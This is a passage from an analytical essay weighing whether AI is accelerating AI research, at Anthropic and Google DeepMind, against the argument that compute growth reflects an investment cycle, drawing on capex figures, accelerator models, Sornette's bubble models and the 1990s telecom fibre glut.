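METR's finding has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed it, but agreed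 that catastrophic risk from them was low. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International reported on an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

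Both reports could be accurate. Anthropic may have organised more of its research around AI agents, or may have been catching up with its rivals. The companies also use different indexes, and an acceleration that is clear on one might not appear on the other. Still, if AI assistance reliably doubled the pace of research, a company as well equipped as Google would probably have noticed. Its report is a good reason not to generalise Anthropic's finding to the whole industry.

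Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic would not show that progress had become self-accelerating. A new tool can double researchers' productivity once and then add no further growth. If the pace stays at the doubled rate, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model projects four to five years' worth. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who point out that METR's data fit both cases. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on each gain speeding up the next.

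### Objections and replies

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that more computing and better algorithms have repeatedly produced qualitative improvements in AI. Developers trained GPT-4 with roughly 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote fluent but largely meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. They offer this history in reply to a common objection that more inputs don't guarantee more ability, since companies can use chips badly or for advertising, and a model can score better on tests without doing better research.

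That history makes it reasonable to expect more gains as the totals grow, but it doesn't identify a total at which AI will be able to do research unaided. Measures of research itself are better than chip totals, though many of them also measure inputs. For example, the rise in OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents shows that they used the agents more, but not how much more they discovered. OpenAI now separates inputs, such as spending, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on its own version of the capabilities index.

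Critics also argue that returns diminish because the easiest improvements come first, so each further gain may take more effort. For example, the first AI researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this pattern would produce a brief burst of progress instead of a sustained acceleration. But their estimate for the crossing argument already includes diminishing returns, and effort that grows fivefold a year can offset much of the slowdown.

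This reply is stronger for the crossing argument than for the feedback argument. Diminishing returns reduce the speed-up without removing it when effort grows for outside reasons, but if effort grows only because software improves, returns that are slightly too weak turn acceleration into a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's report as finding no strong diminishing returns so far. This favours the feedback argument, but one company's experience over about a year covers too few model generations to establish the long-run value of r.

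Perhaps the most serious objection is that experiments need compute. AI researchers can propose thousands of changes to a training method, but testing them often takes thousands of chips for days or weeks. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers' effort and the compute available for experiments. A hundredfold increase in effort with the same compute would then raise the pace only tenfold. If every new idea needed its own experiment and the chips were already fully occupied, additional researchers would add almost nothing.

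MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant intellectual labour would improve the experiments. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of years choosing and designing each one, reuse old data, and replace some tests with simulations or theory. Better software would also let the same chips run more experiments. METR saw no clear bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the assessment, according to Globaia.

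These replies suggest that a shortage of experiments would limit an acceleration rather than prevent it. The limit could still be severe if developers can confirm improvements only in very large training runs, which become more expensive as models grow. The pace of research would then depend heavily on how quickly companies add chips and power, and a collapse in investment could delay the threshold by years.

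## The argument that the totals reflect an investment cycle

How much a collapse in investment would slow AI depends on how far the growth in computing comes from higher spending rather than better chips. New capacity is the product of spending and price-performance, or computing power per dollar. If these grow x-fold and q-fold a year, the share of the growth due to money, measured in logarithms, is

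ln x ÷ (ln x + ln q).

### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers' capex is growing about 70% a year and that the price-performance of AI chips has historically improved about 30% a year. Together, these rates imply that new capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for 67% of that growth. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is that price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and spending accounts for 57% of the growth.

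Both inputs match their original sources, though they measure slightly different things. Epoch AI calculated the capex figure from the securities filings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, adding cash spending on property and equipment to new finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit. A line fitted to the logarithm of this spending from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 gave growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. The figure covers all of the companies' capital spending, including warehouses, because they do not disclose how much went to AI.

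The 1.49-fold growth in price-performance is adjusted for inflation, but the capex figures are not. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew 45% a year without that adjustment. Multiplying 1.45 by the 1.72-fold growth in capex gives 2.49, almost exactly the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly additions since 2024. Spending then accounts for 59% of the growth.

Epoch AI's estimates of spending on chips alone provide a more direct check. In 2025 dollars, this spending rose from $22.4 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 1.76-fold a year. Capex was therefore a fair stand-in for chip spending over this period. But the growth rate changed greatly between 2024 and 2025.

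| Year | Chip spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought | Money's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold | 85% |
| 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold | 43% |

In 2025, with the switch to Blackwell, better chips contributed more to the growth in computing power than extra spending. The last column depends somewhat on how performance is measured. The measure used here rates Nvidia's GB300 a third higher per dollar than the GB200, although the two have about the same 8-bit speed. If computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates in H100-equivalents, extra spending accounted for 49% of the growth. The "more than half" figure is therefore right for the period as a whole but not for 2025, its latest full year.

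If spending stopped growing, quarterly additions would still grow 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year. If spending halved, they would fall by about 25–35%. This arithmetic does not explain why companies spend, though. People who expect a capability threshold would also expect companies to spend heavily before it.

The boom also affects price-performance. A Federal Reserve (2026) note describes high-bandwidth memory as a binding constraint as models grow, and *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that memory suppliers have gained unprecedented pricing power. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. So some of the recent growth in spending probably paid for higher prices. In a slump these prices would tend to fall, so capacity would drop by less than spending.

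### How investment can fall while demand grows

Economists have long explained investment cycles with a model called the accelerator. Companies keep their capacity at a fixed multiple v of demand D, so the new investment they need is

I = v × (Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁).

Investment depends on the change in demand, not its level. Suppose v, the capacity needed per unit of demand, is 2 and demand goes from 225 to 300 to 350. The capacity needed goes from 450 to 600 to 700, so investment falls from 150 to 100 even though demand keeps rising. If demand then stayed at 350, new investment would be zero.

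Investment falls less when companies also have to replace worn-out equipment. Alphabet assumes that servers last six years. If an industry replaced a sixth of its capacity every year, its investment in the same example would fall only 11%, from 225 to 200. AI companies have much less old equipment to replace, because they bought two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 alone. Most of it will not be due for replacement until about 2031.

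Falling prices per unit of computing make dollar spending even more sensitive to slower growth in demand. Suppose the capacity customers want triples in a year, from 1 unit to 3, so companies add 2 units. If demand only doubles the next year, they have to add 3 units, but each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, so their spending stays flat. If demand grows 1.5-fold instead, they add 1.5 units and spend half as much as the year before. Chip makers would regard that as a crash, even though demand for computing had grown by 50%.

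Anthropic's revenue has already followed the pattern in the first example. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), a securities filing put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue grew 144% from the first. In dollars, revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. If Anthropic needed new capacity in proportion to its extra revenue, it would have needed a fifth less in the third quarter than in the second. However, a shortage of computing may have held revenue back, in which case the slower growth would be a poor guide to demand.

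In practice, companies build for the demand they expect, which makes investment even less stable. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Growth of 10% a month multiplies demand by 9.8 in two years, while 12% a month multiplies it by 15.2. A company that builds for 12% growth and gets 10% will have about a third of its capacity idle after two years. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that AI developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They lose money if they buy too much and lose customers if they buy too little.

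### Building delays and duplicate orders

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a demand forecast can go badly wrong in that time. Suppose a company needs 100 units of capacity, expects demand to double every year, and orders enough to have 400 in two years. If demand grows 1.5-fold a year instead, the company needs only 225 when the new sites open. Demand then takes another 17 months to reach 400, and the company has no reason to add capacity until then.

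The cuts would probably fall first on chips. A developer is likely to finish a half-built building but can fill it with servers later, when chips are better and cheaper. Quarterly additions could therefore drop while satellite images still showed construction under way.

Shortages can also inflate orders. Suppose customers need 100 chips and suppliers can make only 80. Customers who expect to receive 80% of any order will order 125 to get the 100 they need. Suppliers can then fill only 64% of each order, so customers raise their orders to 156, even though they still need only 100. Once suppliers can make 100 chips, customers cancel the excess, and total orders fall by more than a third.

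Duplication among AI's inputs is best documented in requests for grid connections. Epoch AI's totals count sales, so they would include duplicate chip orders only if customers accepted delivery. However, duplicate orders would enter the order books and backlogs that companies cite as evidence of demand. The same final demand can also appear in several backlogs. If Anthropic agrees to rent Google's chips, the contract adds to Google's backlog, and Google's purchase of those chips adds to Broadcom's.

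### Suppliers who support their customers' debt

In some deals, the companies that sell AI hardware also help their customers to borrow for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how this worked for Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who have three different levels of protection:

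| Debt | Interest rate | If Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before the junior debt, with Broadcom's support |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, without support |

Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, provides no money upfront. It promises to cover up to a reported $29 billion of losses on the first two groups if Anthropic defaults and selling the equipment does not raise enough. Google gives similar support to the data centres that will house Anthropic's systems. Five projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which a company called Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf. Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

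This arrangement makes borrowing cheaper while business is good, but it also makes the companies more financially dependent on each other. Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, when used TPUs would be worth little and Broadcom's own sales would probably be falling. If $30 billion of supported debt were outstanding and the equipment sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would owe $18 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing. Until a default, the arrangement adds to chip sales and makes demand look strong.

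### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown faster each year since 2023. The annual figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which uses analysts' average forecasts from 2027 onwards. Part of the 2026 figure must also be an estimate.

| Year | Capex | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | 1.21-fold |
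| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.97-fold |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 1.56-fold |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.73-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.87-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1-fold |

Spending totals depend on which companies and leases analysts include. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which counts Oracle and finance leases, puts hyperscalers' 2025 capital spending at nearly half a trillion dollars.

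Analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. If it did, and price-performance kept improving at recent rates, growth in the computing capacity added each quarter would slow from 2.5-fold a year to about 1.3- to 1.5-fold. But these forecasts have a poor record. The consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), so analysts may be underestimating later years as well.

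Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had not begun to cut back their spending by the autumn of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from their results that they together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined planned spending for the year fell slightly, to $720–740 billion, because Microsoft was waiting for delayed capacity from other companies. Amazon and Google both said they would spend considerably more in 2027.

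These sums are large even for the American economy. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate adds spending on data-centre construction and networking equipment to purchases of computers above their 2015–2022 trend. The figure for computers is the weakest part, because companies may also have bought more of them for other reasons, or cut back elsewhere to pay for AI. Much of the hardware is imported, so the boom adds less to American output than the 1.4% suggests.

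Spending is also concentrated in a few companies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle accounted for 13% of capex by all S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and that analysts expect 52% by 2028. It divides investment booms into three phases: investment persists even as borrowing becomes more expensive, returns on new projects fall below the cost of financing them, and companies invest less for a time. With spending this concentrated, a change of plan at only two or three of these companies could be enough to start the last phase.

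### From cash flow to borrowing

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their capital expenditure (capex) out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the five largest hyperscalers' operating cash flow grew 23% a year, while their cash capex grew 70% a year. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though using different starting dates shifted that estimate by about a quarter in either direction.

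The need to borrow grows quickly after that point. If capex and operating cash flow both stand at 100 and continue on trend, capex exceeds cash flow by 47 after one year and by 138 after two. Outside finance would have to almost triple in the second year for capex to grow by its usual 70%.

The third-quarter results broadly fit this forecast. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow, according to Fitzgerald, and the combined figure for those three and Microsoft was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's trends had implied that free cash flow would turn negative later, in early 2027 at Google and late 2027 at Meta. But a single quarter may be unrepresentative, and Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion included a European Commission fine and the cost of stock for TPU sales.

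Profits are a later warning sign than cash flow because companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, which last six years. If the same were true of all four companies, the $210 billion they spent in one quarter would add only about $23 billion a year to their costs for servers and networking. The five hyperscalers remained profitable as cash ran short, but they will keep recording these costs for years even if they stop building.

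FactSet (2026) reported in July that the companies were turning to bonds, new shares and large leases to make up the difference. The Decoder reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to its lenders and suppliers.

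Anthropic's filing shows that the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can meet these commitments only by growing much more or raising a lot of money. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the previous one, and attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the same quarter and its growth at fourfold a year.

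### The fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. At the end of October, Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% in a day, their largest one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) notes that profits and revenue missed analysts' forecasts and that growth in Google's search business had slowed. Amazon fell about 7%, while Microsoft rose about 4% after better results, so investors were evidently still distinguishing between companies.

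The selling spread on November 5. The Philadelphia index of semiconductor companies fell by as much as 11.2% during the day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The price of insuring against a default by the cloud company CoreWeave reached a record high. Investors worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and also that the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, might slow data centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. A fall caused by fear of building restrictions is weak evidence about whether companies have built too much.

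The chip index lost more than 10% in both October and November, which had not happened in two consecutive months since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). It lost about a quarter of its value in all. On December 4, a day after passing 10,000 points, it fell another 6.4% (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). Nvidia fell 7.4% that day as investors again questioned whether AI sales could cover the sector's costs (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, 2026).

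The index was still roughly 30% higher than at the end of 2025. Two days before the latest drop, it had been up 35.9% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). It must therefore have risen about 80% between January and September.

Share prices can fall long before the totals do. Share prices reflect investors' views of profits many years ahead, while chip sales in the next few quarters depend on orders that companies have already placed. A fall in share prices could still slow the build-out by making it more expensive to raise money, just as the hyperscalers have begun to need it.

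### Sornette's models of bubbles

Some people treat the shape of the curve as a warning of a crash. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial markets, developed the best-known models of this kind with several colleagues. In Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette's *Crashes as Critical Points* (2000), traders imitate one another, and the risk of a crash rises as the imitation spreads. Investors will hold a riskier asset only if they expect its price to rise faster, so growth accelerates along with the risk. If h is the chance of a crash per unit of time and κ is the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy, the price must grow at the rate κh as long as there is no crash.

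If h rises towards infinity at a critical date t_c, the logarithm of the price follows

ln p(t) = A − B(t_c − t)^m,

where A is its value at the critical date, B is positive and m lies between 0 and 1. With B = 1 and m = ½, the price grows 1.31-fold, 1.37-fold, 1.51-fold and 2.72-fold in the last four years before t_c. The full model adds oscillations that become faster as the date approaches. The critical date is when a crash is most likely, but the bubble may burst earlier or deflate slowly.

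The models have had some successes. In July 2009 Sornette's group forecast that a bubble in Chinese shares would probably end between July 17 and 27. The Shanghai index peaked on August 4 and had fallen by more than a fifth by the end of the month. But Sornette and Zhou's 2002 forecast that American shares would keep falling into 2004 was wrong, as a long recovery began in March 2003.

The statistical evidence is also disputed. Feigenbaum's *A statistical analysis of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001) examined American share prices before the crash of October 1987. The oscillations were not statistically significant when Feigenbaum left out the final year of data, but a forecaster would want to detect them before that year. The full formula has seven adjustable numbers and can fit many curves, so a good fit to past prices is weak evidence that the next forecast will be right.

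The feedback argument for a capability threshold also predicts accelerating growth. In its hyperbolic form, the quantity itself reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas in Sornette's formula only the growth rate does. Both curve upwards on a logarithmic chart, and a few years of noisy data could not distinguish them. Sornette has applied such curves to long-run growth as well as to bubbles. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Johansen and Sornette fitted related formulas to population, economic output and share prices. They estimated a critical date of about 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a transition to a new regime.

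The AI totals give little support to either interpretation of an accelerating curve, because quarterly additions of computing capacity have slowed since 2023. Hyperscalers' capex is the exception. It grew 1.56-fold in 2024, 1.73-fold in 2025 and 1.87-fold in 2026, but it includes both AI and ordinary spending. The companies spent $97 billion in 2020, before the boom. If ordinary spending has stayed at about $100 billion a year, the remainder grew 2.6-fold in 2024, 2.2-fold in 2025 and 2.1-fold in 2026. Growth in AI spending would then have slowed even as growth in total capex rose.

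### Replies to the investment-cycle argument

The most direct reply is that customers are already paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, which Epoch AI calls the fastest growth of any company of its size in history. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, and revenue from its Azure cloud business grew 48%. The companies that buy most AI chips also have other large, profitable businesses, unlike many of the telecoms companies that failed in the early 2000s. These facts make an immediate glut unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years, because in the accelerator model investment can fall while revenue is still growing quickly.

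Customers have also contracted for much of the capacity in advance. Google Cloud had a backlog of more than $460 billion in the spring of 2026, and Fluidstack's initial leases at one of the sites for Anthropic run for ten years. Such contracts make a provider much safer than one that builds without committed customers, but only if the customers can pay, and Anthropic's own commitments depend on revenue it has yet to earn. Providers have also committed to future spending. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. Contracts like these would keep construction going for some time after demand weakened, so the totals would continue to rise while losses accumulated.

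Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on leading developers' computing growth. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and much of the financing was arranged before revenue surged in 2026. They lent $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest. Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

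The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. Both views may be right about different companies. The Information spoke with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that cannot borrow as cheaply as a project backed by Broadcom or Google.

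The Anthropic deals are good evidence that lenders will finance tens of billions of dollars for the largest developers on the basis of future revenue, but weaker evidence that they will finance hundreds of billions. At the same cost per gigawatt, equipment for 20 gigawatts would cost almost $700 billion, twenty times the first deal and more than double the value of the bonds that the largest cloud companies were expected to issue in 2026. Epoch AI also published its study in August, before share prices fell in the autumn and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record.

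## Earlier build-outs that followed steep growth claims

In the late 1990s, lenders and shareholders funded telecoms companies to lay optical fibre across the United States and under the oceans, in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. Some people put the doubling time at three months (16-fold a year) or four (eightfold). Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, was among the first to show that traffic was doubling only once a year.

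### What internet traffic did

Until the end of 1994, the US government funded the main American backbone, the long-distance part of the internet, and measured its traffic well. Later totals are estimates, because private companies seldom published theirs. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) gives figures for each December up to 2000, and *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko) extends them to 2002.

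| Period (December to December) | Traffic, terabytes a month | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 1.0 to 16.3 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 1994 to 1996 | 16.3 to 1,500 | 9.6 | 3.7 months |
| 1996 to 2002 | 1,500 to 80,000–140,000 | 1.9–2.1 | 11–13 months |

The claim was therefore roughly true for two years, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. By the end of 1996, traffic was about 23 times what it would have been if it had doubled every year since 1994. It then went back to doubling yearly, so the surge appears on a logarithmic chart as a jump in level. Average growth from the end of 1994 to the end of 1998 was still more than fourfold a year, although the surge had ended two years earlier.

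Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that 16-fold yearly growth from the end of 1994 would have brought backbone traffic to about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Spread over 500 million users, that is 1.5 million bits a second per user, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and were online for less than an hour a day. Actual traffic was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the claim implied.

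### How the claim spread

The claim came from UUNET, an internet carrier owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces its first formal appearance to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cites an industry association that found it in a WorldCom press release from February 1997. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* repeated the claim, crediting UUNET on one page but stating it as fact in the introduction, so journalists and analysts could then cite the government. A UUNET executive was still making the claim in September 2000.

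UUNET's figures seem to have described its network's capacity instead of its traffic. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, Odlyzko notes that O'Dell himself wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Odlyzko also found a recorded exchange in which an engineer asked UUNET's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing the mismatch.

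Capacity is a poor measure of traffic because network owners often add it faster than traffic grows. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States grew about 20-fold (88% a year), while capacity grew about 100-fold (165% a year). When a British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third, according to daily records that Coffman and Odlyzko checked. The network had announced that afternoon use had already nearly reached the new limit, which seemed to confirm some investors' belief that any new capacity would fill up at once.

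Many engineers knew that the claim was false, and Odlyzko later summarised the reasons they gave him for staying silent. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, feared that if they reported slower growth, customers would conclude that it was losing market share. Other engineers did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, or found the claim useful when asking for bigger budgets. AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko persuaded its staff that it was only doubling, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant that its market share was doubling.

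### The fibre glut

Investors made a second mistake when they applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of that network's bandwidth. Private data lines and similar services used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. If each part kept growing at its actual rate, total demand four years later would be

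0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 4.0

times as large, which agrees with Odlyzko's estimate of what happened. With internet traffic doubling every 100 days, the first term alone would have been about 2,500.

Over the same four years, companies increased the length of American long-distance fibre fivefold, and new equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, 125 times the growth in demand. Someone who believed the growth claim could have predicted a shortage from the same plans.

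According to Laser Focus World, the United States had 170 million kilometres of fibre by the end of 2001, counting each strand in a cable separately, and 23% of it, or about 39 million kilometres, was in long-haul networks. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) reports Odlyzko's estimate that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

The most quoted measures of the glut exaggerate the waste. Dreazen cites an estimate that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use. But extra strands cost little compared with digging a trench, so a sensible company lays many more than it needs at first and adds the expensive electronics as demand grows. Traffic used 5–15% of the capacity that companies had fully equipped. Even that was low, partly because some 40 companies ran parallel backbones and kept spare links in case of failure. In *As fiber optics companies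 fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, Fordahl (2002) reports that some analysts doubted there was a glut at all and blamed companies that had pursued growth above all else.

Prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two successive years. A carrier whose traffic doubled while its price per unit fell by that much would have had 70% of the previous year's revenue (2 × 0.35 = 0.7). Traffic could therefore grow as Odlyzko had measured and still leave companies unable to pay their debts. In July 2002 Michael Powell, the chief American telecoms regulator, told senators that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in two years. He added that, by some estimates, it owed nearly $1 trillion (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006)).

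Global Crossing built a worldwide fibre network and went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* recounts that WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Fraud made WorldCom's collapse worse, but it doesn't explain why so many honest competitors also failed. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, counts more than 60 telecoms bankruptcies by 2002.

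The fibre remained usable after companies that owned it went bankrupt. Those that emerged without their old debts could sell capacity cheaply, and some survivors bought weaker rivals. Companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles of fibre in the United States, the most since 2000, although much of the old fibre was still unused. By then they were mostly building for particular customers.

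### Forecasts of computers' electricity use

Forecasts of electricity demand relied on the same kind of reasoning. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory soon estimated that office and network equipment used about 2%, and data centres used around 2% in 2010. Later forecasts repeated the error on a world scale, including a 2017 projection, described in Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use*, that data centres could account for more than a fifth of global energy use by 2030.

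*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that projections of steep growth in data-centre energy use had greatly underestimated efficiency gains. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew to about 6.5 times its earlier level, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Computing grew about 1.26-fold a year and the computing done per unit of electricity grew about 1.25-fold. Electricity use grows by the ratio of these two rates, so it rose less than 1% a year.

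How flat the plateau appears depends on the model. *How much energy do data centers use?* reviews 258 estimates and considers the global models of only two research groups credible. The group behind *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* puts 2020 use at 196 terawatt-hours, while the other puts it at 400. With levels this far apart, the groups' estimates of the trend may differ too.

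The plateau depended on efficiency improving almost as fast as computing grew, and some of the efficiency gains could happen only once. Companies moved work from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which use much less electricity for cooling, and ran several customers' software on one machine so that fewer machines sat mostly idle. Based on the IEA's 2025 averages, moving a server from an enterprise site to a hyperscale one cuts its electricity use by about 40%. After that move, perfect cooling and power supply would save only another 12% or so. Masanet and colleagues expected efficiency to offset roughly one more doubling of computing, which would have taken three years at the earlier pace. UCSB Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* reports that they warned industry and governments against complacency.

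AI then made computing grow much faster than its energy efficiency. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 and 176 in 2023, with the increase largely due to servers with AI chips. In 2025 AI chips' computing per watt improved by about 35%, faster than efficiency had during the plateau, but total computing capacity tripled. Anyone who extrapolated the plateau from 2018 therefore underestimated data centres' electricity use, the opposite of Huber and Mills's mistake.

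### Britain's railway mania

In the 1840s, British investors put large sums into railways on the basis of traffic forecasts that could be as careless as UUNET's. Odlyzko quotes a description of a "traffic taker" whom a railway's promoters sent out in 1844 to estimate its future business. He counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, doubled or trebled the result to allow for development, and calculated that sheep alone would earn the line 15%.

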